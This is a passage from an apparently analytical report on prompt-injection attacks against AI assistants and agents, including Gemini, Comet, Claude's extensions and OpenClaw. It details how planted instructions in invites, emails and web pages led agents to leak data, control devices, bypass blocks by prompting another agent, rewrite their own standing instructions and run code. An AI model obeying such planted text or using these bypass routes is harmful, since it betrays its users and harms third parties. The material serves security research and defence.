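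The user can easily undo some of this damage, for example by restoring a deleted meeting or file. But nobody can recall an email that a customer has already read. The harm can also reach people who have never used an AI assistant, since a colleague who receives a message from the user's real account has little reason to doubt it. These attacks do leave traces that a silent leak doesn't, such as a copy of an email in the sent folder, although an assistant with permission to send mail may also have permission to delete that copy.

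### "Invitation Is All You Need"

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested how much harm an outsider could do through Google's Gemini. They attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices.

The planted instructions were usually in the title of a calendar invitation, and sometimes in the subject line of an email. The user triggered the attack by asking Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings they had that week. In many of the tests, Gemini listed the meetings and acted on the instructions only after the user thanked it.

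Gemini divided its work among smaller agents, such as one for the calendar and another for the smart home. Google let only a central model start these agents, which should have prevented the calendar agent from switching on a boiler. But the calendar agent passed the events it found to the central model, including their titles, so text planted in a title reached the one component that could start the smart-home agent.

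In this way, the researchers opened the windows in a flat, turned on the boiler and controlled the lights. They deleted a randomly chosen meeting, added new ones and had Google Assistant read out abuse. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. The researchers used this to stream video of the victim through Zoom. Gemini's own agents didn't need access to the camera because Zoom already had it. The researchers also estimated the phone's location from its internet address, started a file download, and leaked the titles of six meetings and the subject of an email through the phone's browser.

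Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios as demonstrated, which is slightly high. The scenario involving false information in Gemini's memory relies on earlier work by Johann Rehberger, who also found the Bard flaw. They describe phishing and a self-spreading email as extensions of attacks they carried out.

They ranked the harms by adapting a cybersecurity standard from the car industry. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, and what the user has to do. Most of the attacks score 3 for equipment, opportunity and time and 2 for everything else, for an average of 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed to count as "very likely". A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.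 The researchers also estimated how much their proposed defences would reduce each risk.

| Harm | Risk without the defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the user, opened windows, leaked emails, self-spreading email | Critical | Medium |
| Leaked meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, unwanted download | Medium | Very low |
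| False information | Low | Very low |

The paper's headline finding is that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but ten of the 14 threats in its table have that rating, which is 71%. The difference may come from counting the video attack twice, because the researchers carried it out through both an invitation and an email. That would make 11 out of 15, or 73%.

The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. It doesn't include how often the model obeys or how often anyone tries, so "very likely" doesn't mean that Gemini users should have expected an attacker to open their windows. The headline finding depends much more on the impact ratings. If every "very likely" attack were only "likely", the same ten harms would still rate as high or worse. But those ten include switching someone's lights on or off, which few people would consider as serious as revealing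 their location.

The estimates for the defences are less certain. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and several months of work to get past the defences. They based these scores on judgement and didn't test them against a protected system.

Google received the report on 22 February 2025 and made its changes before the researchers published in August. It extended the approval step to many kinds of risky actions, including controlling devices and moving from one app to another. It also improved its checks on web addresses and its classifier for planted instructions, then reran the researchers' attacks with many variations. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them on Google's live products.

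Nassi and colleagues also recommend that assistants report every action they take and offer a button to reverse it. Reversing an action would help with an open window, but not with a video that a stranger has already watched. They also point out that the attacker might be a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Google Calendar's setting for blocking invitations from unknown senders does little against such an attacker.

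### A calendar event that leaks data

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published another attack on Gemini that began with a calendar invitation. In *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, the attacker planted instructions in the event's description, and Gemini followed them when the user asked a question such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones. It then created a new event with the summary in its description and told the user that the time was free.

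According to Miggo, the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar set-ups. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) says the description became visible to the event's participants. Either way, the attacker needed some access to the new event, so the attack best suits a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. An outsider would be a threat mainly where a company shares its calendars widely or the assistant can add guests to an event.

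Host lists and checks on web addresses would not have stopped this attack, because the data never left Google Calendar. An assistant can leak data through any place where it can write and the attacker can read, such as a shared document, a team wiki or a folder that a contractor can open. A developer listing the ways data could leave Gemini might easily omit permission to create events, because it looks harmless. Saving the text was enough in Miggo's attack, whereas in ReLeak's saved-file attack the data left through a link that Microsoft's servers followed. Developers therefore need to know who can read each place the assistant writes to, which can change whenever someone edits a sharing setting.

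Software could check a calendar event before saving it, for example by allowing a summary of private meetings only if the event is private. Asking the user to approve the event could also work if the request showed the full description. The user had only asked whether they were free, so a request to create an event would have looked odd.

Google confirmed the flaw and mitigated it, but Miggo doesn't explain how Google did so. Google was already using a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed this one. Miggo says this is because each instruction could have been a reasonable request from the user, which fits the problems with classifiers described earlier. The demonstration concerned meetings on Saturday 19 July, and 19 July was a Saturday in 2025, so Miggo probably ran it while Google was introducing its new defences or soon afterwards. Gemini evidently could still create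 an event then without asking the user.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as needing no user interaction, but the user did have to ask Gemini a question. Like EchoLeak, the attack needed a question but no click.

### Varonis's test of an agent that answers email

If an assistant can send email, an attacker may be able to get data just by asking for it. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes in full the test in which an OpenClaw agent emailed mock cloud keys and 247 invented customer records to an outsider. The agent monitored a Gmail inbox, so the attacks probably began when the emails arrived, with no click from the user.

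Varonis tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, each with two sets of instructions. The stricter set required the agent to verify people's identities before acting on sensitive requests. Both requests for data succeeded under both sets. The customer file included phone numbers, contract dates and details of about $1.28 million in monthly revenue. After sending the keys, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had broken its own rule.

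The agent did better with two attacks that depended on suspicious websites. One email offered a $100 gift card. With the looser instructions, the agent opened the phishing page and filled in the form with made-up details. When the site rejected them, the agent identified the page as a scam. With the stricter instructions, it refused at once. The other email asked it to connect a fake timesheet app to its Google account. The agent inspected the request, visited the site behind it and stopped before granting access.

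Varonis calls these attacks "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from indirect prompt injection, which it says hides commands in material the model processes. In agent phishing, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking request and the agent fulfils it without checking who sent it. The distinction is useful for choosing defences, since a filter that looks for hidden commands is unlikely to catch a polite request for a customer list. But Varonis concedes that some of its tests fall between the two, and the damage is the same. The agent needs to establish that the sender is a colleague entitled to the data, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also identify as the hard part.

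Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the results don't show how often an agent would make these mistakes. It says that adding an email safety section to the instructions helped with the less serious attacks but did not fully protect the credentials.

Its more reliable suggestion is to require a person's approval before the agent emails an address for the first time. That rule would have stopped both leaks if the software treated an address as known only when the user had written to it before. If receiving a message were enough, the attacker's first email would put the attacker's address on the approved list. The rule wouldn't stop the agent from sending harmful messages to colleagues, who are already in the address book. Varonis also warns about these messages, because they come from a trusted company account.

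### Why a browser agent has access to every login

A connector gives an assistant access to a particular service, which can limit that access, for example to reading only. A browser agent normally has no such limit because it uses the user's logins. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives their browser a small piece of data called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie with later requests so the user doesn't have to enter a password for every page. The site receives the same cookie whether the user or the agent clicks a button.

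CyberScoop reported that the browser agent has full access to a user's password manager if the user is already signed in, and can change its settings and passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sums up the general problem as "the session is the credential". Each time the user logs in to another site, the agent gains access to it too, without anyone approving another connector.

In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, generally stops code on one site from reading what another site shows the user. A recipe page, for example, can't read the bank account open in the next tab. A browser agent can read both pages, as the user can, and may carry information from one to the other.

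Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, instructions planted on one page could get the agent to read data from another site. The same-origin policy still restricted the code on each page, but not the agent.

### PleaseFix

On 3 March, Zenity (2026), which sells security software for AI agents, announced a group of attacks called PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades people to run a harmful command. The first two attacks targeted Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Both began with a calendar invitation and took effect when the user asked Comet to accept or deal with the meeting.

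In the first attack, Comet leaked a file from the user's computer. Most browsers can display files stored on the same computer, but normally only when the user opens them. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the invitation sent Comet to the researchers' website, where further instructions led it to search the user's folders and open a file containing dummy passwords. Comet then sent out the contents by visiting a web address that included them. It displayed a warning in one run, but only after it had sent the data, and displayed none in another run that took place in the background. The researchers had refined the invitation on their own test account until it worked reliably.

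Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and in January issued a fix that blocked the agent from opening local files, whatever its instructions. Four days later, Zenity found that writing a file's address in a different way got past the block. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed that it worked. But Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports that the researchers then found another variation that got through. Microsoft's link filter had the same weakness in EchoLeak. A check made when the browser opens the file wouldn't depend on how the address was written.

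The second attack used 1Password, a password manager that Perplexity had made available in Comet through a browser extension. Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires a long secret key as well as a password. But Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on 1Password found that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the user's vault automatically. Comet could therefore open the vault, reveal a password and send it to the researchers.

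In a more serious version, Comet changed the password for the whole 1Password account to one the researchers had chosen, then leaked the account's email address and secret key. An attacker with all three could sign in from elsewhere and read everything in the vault. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity at sign-in, would have prevented that sign-in, but it would not have stopped Comet from leaking individual passwords, because the user had already signed in.

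1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but published an advisory and added two options in January 2026. Users can turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. The confirmation appears in a window that the agent can't see. Otherwise, an agent that can click anything on the screen might approve its own request.

Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions and made Comet ask for confirmation more often. It also let users block the agent from particular sites, which would have stopped the 1Password attack. However, The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* notes that only the block on local files is on by default. Users have to turn on the site block and both 1Password options themselves, which those who have never heard of the attack are unlikely to do.

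Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, said in the announcement: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." According to the same announcement, Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before publication. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the technical accounts support Bargury's. Perplexity blocked one attack route and made another harder to use, but Comet could still treat an outsider's instructions as part of the user's task.

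At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity extended PleaseFix to five browser agents. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension. The attack began with an email and a request to summarise the inbox. Claude leaked the victim's Gmail and shared their Google Drive files with the attacker, who then used password-reset emails to take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts.

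The attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. Claude showed the victim a plan to read emails and help with Drive, and the victim approved it because it sounded reasonable. Approving such a broad plan gives little protection. A request listing each person who would get access to the files would have been much easier to judge.

Zenity also got OpenAI's Atlas to send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. In another test, Atlas filled the victim's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards prevented Atlas from checking out, so it prompted Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. A restriction on one agent may therefore fail if that agent can prompt another to take the blocked action. Zenity reported these findings to Anthropic and OpenAI, but its overview doesn't mention a fix from either company.

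### ShadowPrompt

In March 2026, the security company Koi published ShadowPrompt, an earlier flaw of a different kind in Anthropic's Chrome extension. It let any website send Claude a request as if the user had typed it. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page, without clicking anything on it or asking Claude a question.

Koi's *ShadowPrompt* traces the attack to two ordinary software bugs. The extension accepted requests from every web address under claude.ai, although it needed to accept them only from the main site. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from bots, made by Arkose Labs. An old version of the puzzle was still online, and a bug in it let other websites run their own code at that address. Each bug had limited effect alone, but together they let a stranger's website send requests directly to Claude.

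Claude could then act on any site where the user was logged in. In its demonstration, Koi stole a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the victim's chats or sent email in their name. More than three million people used the extension.

In PleaseFix, Comet's software delivered the invitation correctly, but the model followed the instructions in it instead of treating them as information. In ShadowPrompt, as with the Reprompt link, the software delivered the attacker's text as the user's own request, so training Claude to ignore commands in web pages would have done little to stop the attack.

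The bugs were also easier to fix. Koi reported them on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed them the next day. By 15 January, Anthropic had changed the extension to accept requests only from the exact address of its main site. Arkose Labs fixed the puzzle on 19 February, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. Koi retested everything five days later and found the attack no longer worked.

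But the extension still trusted anything that ran on the main claude.ai site. In May, the browser-security company LayerX showed that another Chrome extension could insert code there and give Claude commands, including commands to act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had closed two reports about rogue extensions as resolved, but the researchers considered the fix only partial. These attacks are harder to carry out than ShadowPrompt because the victim must first install the rogue extension.

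## How an email or invite can end in code running on the user's computer

Most of the attacks described so far stayed inside the user's online accounts, although Comet also read files from the computer. If an attacker can run a program of their choice on that computer, that program can copy documents the user never connected to the assistant, collect passwords saved in the browser, and keep running after the user closes the assistant.

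### What has to be in place

Planted instructions lead to remote code execution on the user's machine only if all of the following are true:

- Outside content reaches the model, for example in an email, a calendar entry or a web page.
- The same session can run commands, or can save files that some program later runs.
- The code runs with the user's own privileges instead of in a sandbox.
- The software doesn't ask the user first.

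OpenClaw can run commands on the user's computer, whereas an office assistant that only searches mail and drafts replies can't, however badly its model behaves. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey by Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), describes how OpenClaw connects a model to the file system, command line, browser and other parts of the operating system on Windows, macOS or Linux. A sentence typed into WhatsApp can therefore lead to a command running on the owner's computer. People install OpenClaw for this ability, perhaps to have it rename three hundred photos while they are out.

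Saving files can be as dangerous as running commands, because many programs load the add-ons or start-up scripts they find in particular folders. If an assistant can write to one of those folders, an attacker may be able to get it to save code there that another program will run.

Code running with the user's privileges doesn't have complete control of the machine. On a work laptop without administrator rights, it usually can't change the operating system or read another user's files. But it can still open anything the employee can, which on most laptops includes nearly everything an attacker would want.

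### The Claude Desktop Extensions case

On 9 February 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, which describes an attack on the desktop version of Claude. The attack involves extensions that users install with one click. Each extension contains an MCP server, a program that gives a model tools. Chrome extensions run inside the browser's sandbox, but LayerX found that these desktop extensions ran as ordinary programs that could read files, run commands, use stored credentials and change system settings.

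The researchers gave Claude access to Google Calendar and to a second extension, Desktop Commander, which runs commands. They created a calendar entry with instructions to download some code and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude treated these instructions as part of the user's request and ran the code through Desktop Commander. LayerX reports that no confirmation request appeared.

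The researchers hadn't disguised the instructions. The user's vague request probably explains much of why Claude followed them, because calendar entries often contain things the user wants done. If the entry had been a reminder to book a table for six, a helpful assistant would have booked it. LayerX doesn't report whether Claude would also have run the code after a narrower request, such as asking which meetings clash.

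Anthropic explained the missing confirmation differently. It told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts". The two accounts are compatible, because the user had given the tool general permission in advance and so was not asked about this particular command. Someone who lets Desktop Commander run freely is presumably thinking of their own requests, but the permission also covers a command that came from a stranger's calendar entry. Anthropic left the product unchanged, on the grounds that users choose and configure these extensions themselves.

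In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), LayerX researcher Roy Paz compared Claude with Comet, Atlas and Copilot, which he said asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. His colleague Eyal Arazi added that compromising a browser agent doesn't give access to the computer's files. That was wrong about Comet, which could still leak local files when the article appeared on 10 February. Perplexity issued its second fix the next day. Arazi's other point, that a browser's sandbox makes it much harder to run code on the computer itself, is sounder.

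There is also some dispute over whether the extensions were sandboxed. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a digest of an article in The Register, says they were marketed as sandboxed, with permission controls. LayerX replied that any container around them fell well short of what people expect from a sandbox. Desktop Commander could run commands on the user's own system, as it was designed to, and this matters more for the attack than whether the extensions are called sandboxed.

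### How many people were exposed, and how badly

LayerX counted more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but not how many of those users had both a source of outside content and an extension that could run commands. Geordie AI, which sells security software for AI agents, reports in *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* that a default installation of Claude Desktop can't run code, and that users have to turn on the calendar connector, sign in to Google and separately install a tool such as Desktop Commander. Fewer than 10,000 people were therefore open to this attack, perhaps far fewer, although people who install a tool for running commands are probably also keen to connect their other services.

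Geordie AI also corrects LayerX's description of "full system privileges". The extensions have the privileges of whoever is running Claude Desktop, so the attack is worse on an administrator's account than on a standard one.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Geordie AI proposes 7.6 to 8.0, because the attack needs a particular set-up and a request from the user. The Log4Shell flaw of 2021 scored 10.0 because it let an attacker take over a server without any action by the victim. But under version 3 of the scoring formula, a flaw that would otherwise score 10.0 still scores 9.6 if it needs user interaction, so most of the disagreement is about how much the set-up should count.

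### Was it zero-click?

LayerX calls the attack zero-click and says it needs no user interaction, but its demonstration starts with a user typing a request. The attack is zero-click only in the looser sense used for assistants, and "zero-click on a request" would be a more accurate label.

The case is also slightly further from a true zero-click attack than EchoLeak was. In EchoLeak, the employee asked for information, and any question that brought up the attacker's email would trigger the attack. Here the user asked Claude to act and let it decide which actions to take. A cautious user could avoid doing that, but it is hard to blame anyone who does it, because much of the appeal of a personal assistant is being able to hand over a calendar and not think about it.

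### The OpenClaw mail case

In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the pseudonymous security researcher veganmosfet (2026) installed OpenClaw with its standard settings on a new Linux machine and turned on its Gmail feature as the documentation describes. An email then gave the researcher control of the machine, without the owner opening the message or asking the assistant to do anything. Under the labels used earlier, this attack is zero-click on arrival.

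Several settings combined to make this possible:

- **Mail started the agent.** Gmail notified OpenClaw of each new message, and OpenClaw opened a separate session to deal with it.
- **That session had every tool.** By default, OpenClaw didn't limit what a session started by a stranger's email could do.
- **The sandbox was optional.** Unless the owner turned it on, the agent could do whatever the owner's account could do.
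- **Added plugins needed no signature.** OpenClaw loaded plugins, which extend what it can do, without any cryptographic check of where they came from.

OpenClaw handles mail in a session that is separate from the owner's main chat and reports back to it with a summary. The documentation calls this session "isolated", but only the conversation is isolated, and the session has the same access to the computer as the main chat.

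OpenClaw surrounded the email with strong warnings that the text was untrusted and that the model shouldn't run commands mentioned there. But it put both the warnings and the email in the user role, which normally holds the owner's own words. Veganmosfet asked the project to use the tool role instead, and later got the same result with mail that arrived in the tool role. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely more on how text sounds than on its label.

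The attack worked with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, although each needed its own version of the email. Veganmosfet found both models good at spotting planted instructions and unwilling to run code that looked malicious. That unwillingness didn't help because the model saved the attacker's files without looking inside them and then restarted OpenClaw, which loaded them as a plugin and ran them.

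Veganmosfet tested several OpenClaw versions from February, including one with markers that were harder to forge, but didn't give a success rate for any of them. The attack therefore shows what was possible under the default settings, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

The researcher opens the post by saying that OpenClaw "behaves as expected, designed and documented". The installer warns users about the risks, and the project's security policy excludes prompt injection. However, part of the documented behaviour soon became an official vulnerability. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026), an advisory from 13 March, says that OpenClaw loads plugins from its working folder without asking whether the owner trusts them. OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) gives the vulnerability a severity of 8.6 and lists all versions before 2026.3.12 as affected. The advisory describes an attack on someone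 who runs OpenClaw inside a folder downloaded from a stranger, but the email exploited the same weakness.

Veganmosfet again got untrusted code to run through an email summary with two later models, GPT-5.5 in May (*BrokenClaw Part 6*, 2026) and Claude Opus 4.8 in June (*BrokenClaw Part 7*, 2026).

Other evidence makes these attacks look much harder. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and all of them failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this result would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison thought training was making attacks much harder, but still wouldn't rely on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

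Two differences help reconcile the results. The challenge involved getting the assistant to leak a secret, which a model may be more likely to refuse than a routine-looking maintenance task. Veganmosfet also ran the target and could read the model's reasoning after each attempt. People emailing someone else's assistant usually can't do that, but anyone can install OpenClaw, connect the same model and practise in private. The 6,000 failures are therefore good evidence that casual attackers tend to fail, but only weak evidence that patient ones would.

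### A web page that left standing orders

HiddenLayer's web page attack, mentioned earlier, had a more ordinary trigger. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a page the researchers had prepared, and the model ran their script instead. OpenClaw didn't ask the user to approve the command, and its default settings didn't limit which commands the tool could run.

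With that, the researchers could have done anything the user's account allowed. They chose to add instructions to a file that OpenClaw reads at the start of every chat and also checks for tasks every 30 minutes. From then on, the agent regularly checked the researchers' server for new orders and carried them out. A question had started the attack, but the scheduled checks kept it going even if the user closed the chat or never visited the page again.

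One of those orders collected the keys and tokens that OpenClaw uses to reach AI providers and messaging apps. OpenClaw stored them in an unencrypted file. Even after the owner cleaned up the compromised computer, a thief could keep using the stolen keys from another one until the owner replaced them.

McCauley and colleagues trace much of this to OpenClaw letting the model make security decisions. For example, the system prompt instructed the model to stay out of files beyond its own folder unless the user explicitly requested them, but no software enforced this. They also found that OpenClaw never asked for approval before using a tool, even the first time. A fault in the settings page could mislead even a careful owner by showing the web-reading tool as off when it was on.

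McCauley and colleagues compare the files of standing instructions to memory in an ordinary computer. Operating systems often let a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both, so that an attacker can't write new code and have it run. OpenClaw's model, however, could edit the text that would later direct its behaviour. The researchers recommend making the agent unable to change its instructions, skills or tools without the user's approval.

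Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an attack that reached the user's computer through a settings change. An employee connected OpenClaw to the company's Slack and Google accounts, then gave it a document to work on. Instructions planted in the document led OpenClaw to accept a new chat channel that the researchers controlled. They could then send it orders as if they were its owner. They had it copy files from the computer, delete the originals, and install a standard remote-control program, after which they no longer needed OpenClaw.

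Once the new channel was in place, the settings listed the attacker as authorised, so the attacker no longer had to trick the model. Training the model to ignore planted instructions couldn't have helped after that point. An approval step for changing settings would have had to stop the first malicious change. Zenity Labs calls this attack zero-click, although here too the user had to give the assistant a task that involved the document.

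### What MITRE found in its OpenClaw cases

In February 2026, MITRE included the HiddenLayer demonstration in a rapid investigation for ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Of the investigation's four cases, HiddenLayer's is the only one in which the agent picked up planted instructions while reading a web page for its user. In another, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and used one to give the agent orders directly. In a third, researchers published a skill containing a malicious prompt, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. The fourth was a one-click software flaw.

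MITRE lists the weaknesses that these cases have in common:

- One agent both reads untrusted material and takes powerful actions, with the same memory available for both.
- The memory stores web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry date.
- Deleting files, using credentials and sending data out need no approval.
- Third-party skills run with all of the agent's privileges.
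- Planted instructions can get the agent to switch off its own security features.

An agent's ability to switch off protections is especially serious because it weakens the remedies for the other problems. A sandbox or an approval step does little if the agent can edit the setting that turns it on. The setting has to be stored where the agent can't change it, as McCauley and colleagues also require for the agent's instructions.

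MITRE worked from four incidents reported within ten days, when OpenClaw was about three months old. Its list helps identify weak points in the design, but it can't show how common each one is in practice, and some defaults have changed since.

### A one-click flaw that needed no planted instructions

The one-click case, CVE-2026-25253, gave an attacker the same power over the computer in a different way. OpenClaw's control page, which opens in the owner's browser, holds a token, a piece of data proving that the browser is allowed to control the agent. Because of an ordinary programming mistake, a specially made link could make the page send that token to an attacker.

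According to GitLab, the attacker could then connect to the victim's OpenClaw, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands. Owners who had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own computer were vulnerable too, because their browser made the first outgoing connection.

The token theft didn't involve the model, so a better-trained one wouldn't have prevented it. The owner had to click a link or visit a malicious page, which makes this flaw less convenient for an attacker than the Gmail set-up, where an email was enough. But the attack took milliseconds and didn't depend on how a language model responded.

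It was also much easier to fix. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports a severity of 8.8 and a fix in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), published on 4 February, advised users to update and to replace their tokens if they had browsed untrusted sites with an old version. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

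In early February, only a few days after the fix was released, McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 OpenClaw servers visible from the internet. About a third were running versions from before the fix and were still vulnerable, though some owners probably updated soon afterwards. The count leaves out private installations, which the flaw also affected.

### Code in a sandbox and code on the user's machine

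Reports of "remote code execution" don't always mean that someone took over the user's computer. In ReLeak's sandbox attack, for example, the attacker's program ran only on Microsoft's servers.

A sandbox can also be on the user's side. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files the user gives it, runs in an isolated environment and by default can contact only approved sites. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor got around this restriction. One approved site could receive files on an attacker's behalf, so planted instructions could get Cowork to upload any files it could access. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness, using an approved Microsoft server that passed data on.

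| Where the code runs | What it can normally reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox on the provider's servers | Data that the assistant has placed there | ReLeak's sandbox attack on Copilot |
| An isolated environment for the user's files | The files the user has shared, and approved sites | Claude Cowork |
| The user's computer, without a sandbox | Whatever the user's account can open, change or contact | Claude Desktop Extensions, OpenClaw by default |

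These are the intended limits, but a sandbox can fail, as Microsoft's did in ReLeak. The cases that MITRE collected include commands escaping from a container onto the host computer. The researcher who got administrator access through an exposed OpenClaw control page had it only inside a container. What that access exposed depended on what the owner had made available there, which in this case included credentials for connected applications.

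Some people run Claude Desktop in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files. Geordie AI points out that this protects the real computer from planted instructions that run code, but not the user's calendar and mailbox, because the assistant is still signed in to them. Someone whose important documents are all in Google Drive might lose almost as much as they would without the virtual machine.

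### What OpenClaw's users and developers report

The demonstrations came from people looking for ways to break in. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked instead at problems that OpenClaw's users and developers reported. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 issues labelled security-related in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository. After filtering and manual checks, they kept 162 posts and 180 issues.

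They then matched each report to one or more entries on a standard list of software weaknesses, and found 521 instances of 59 different weaknesses.

| Category | Instances | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | Exposed control pages, weak logins, permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 96 | Chats, keys or files visible to the wrong people |
| Injection | 87 | Untrusted text that affects what the agent or its software does |
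| Execution | 61 | Add-ons or other outside code running with the agent's privileges |
| Secrets | 35 | Passwords and keys stored or sent without enough protection |
| Network | 22 | Services open to the internet, or weak limits on connections |
| Resources | 18 | Agents stuck in loops that use up money or computing power |
| Monitoring | 18 | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Access problems were about twice as common as injection problems. The gap must be wider for planted instructions alone, because the injection category also includes conventional bugs in which software fails to check its input, and these were more typical of the GitHub issues. One Reddit user complained that OpenClaw had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The complaint didn't involve an attacker, but an agent that can send messages without permission has the kind of access an attacker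 would need.

Akhond and colleagues found fewer execution problems, but consider them especially dangerous because they turn a mistake elsewhere into code running on the machine. In the email and web-page demonstrations, too, the planted text was harmless until OpenClaw ran something.

The figures count what people reported, and the researchers didn't test whether each weakness was real or exploitable. The study may also have missed many relevant posts. The researchers used two language models for the first round of filtering, checked 200 of the posts that both had rejected, and found none relevant. With a sample that small, up to about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. That would be around 360 of roughly 24,000, more than twice as many as the study kept. Akhond and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound.

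The mix of categories may also be skewed, because some problems are much easier to notice than others. Anyone can search the internet for exposed control pages, and an agent that uses two million tokens overnight will show up on the bill. But if an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, its owner might not notice and so would not post about it.

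## Which permissions decide how much damage is done

A stranger's calendar invitation led Google's Gemini to leak a user's meetings in one test and to open the windows of a flat in another. In Claude Desktop, a calendar entry let researchers run their code on the user's computer. The model followed planted instructions each time, so the outcomes differed mostly because of what each assistant could do next. Jin and colleagues describe OpenClaw's tools as a "risk-amplification point" because they turn an error in the model's reasoning into an action on a file, device or account.

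### A scale of outcomes

| Outcome | What the assistant must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | Read outside content | A summary that omits a contract deadline, in the Gray Swan competition |
| Lost or altered items | Delete or change items, or write to memory | Gemini deleting a meeting |
| Private data leaked | Read private data and put it where the attacker can read it | EchoLeak |
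| Action taken as the user | Send, share, change settings or control devices | Claude's Chrome extension sharing Drive files |
| Code run in a sandbox | Run programs in an isolated environment | ReLeak's sandbox attack |
| Code run on the user's computer | Run commands, or save files that another program will run, without a sandbox | The OpenClaw mail case |

Jin and colleagues sort attackers' aims into three broader categories: goal hijacking, data exfiltration and destructive execution. The last includes both sending an unauthorised message and running malicious code, which require very different permissions.

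The table lists outcomes roughly by how much further an attacker can go from each one. It isn't a strict ranking of harm, since misleading medical advice could hurt someone far more than a program running in an empty sandbox. Running code in a sandbox is the hardest outcome to place because its effects depend on what the sandbox contains and can connect to. In ReLeak, running code mattered because the program could send data out.

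One outcome can also lead to another. In Zenity's attack on Claude's Chrome extension, access to the victim's email let the attacker use password-reset messages to take over other accounts. An attacker who can run code on the user's computer can achieve almost every other outcome in the table.

### The same invitation, the same email

In Miggo's calendar attack, Gemini could leak the user's meetings without contacting an outside server because it had permission to create events that other people could read. Nassi and colleagues used invitations to operate a boiler and windows, which worked because Gemini could control smart-home devices. Perplexity's Comet browser leaked files because it could open files on the user's computer, and it took over a 1Password account because the password manager was already unlocked. Claude Desktop ran code because the user had installed Desktop Commander, an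 extension for running commands.

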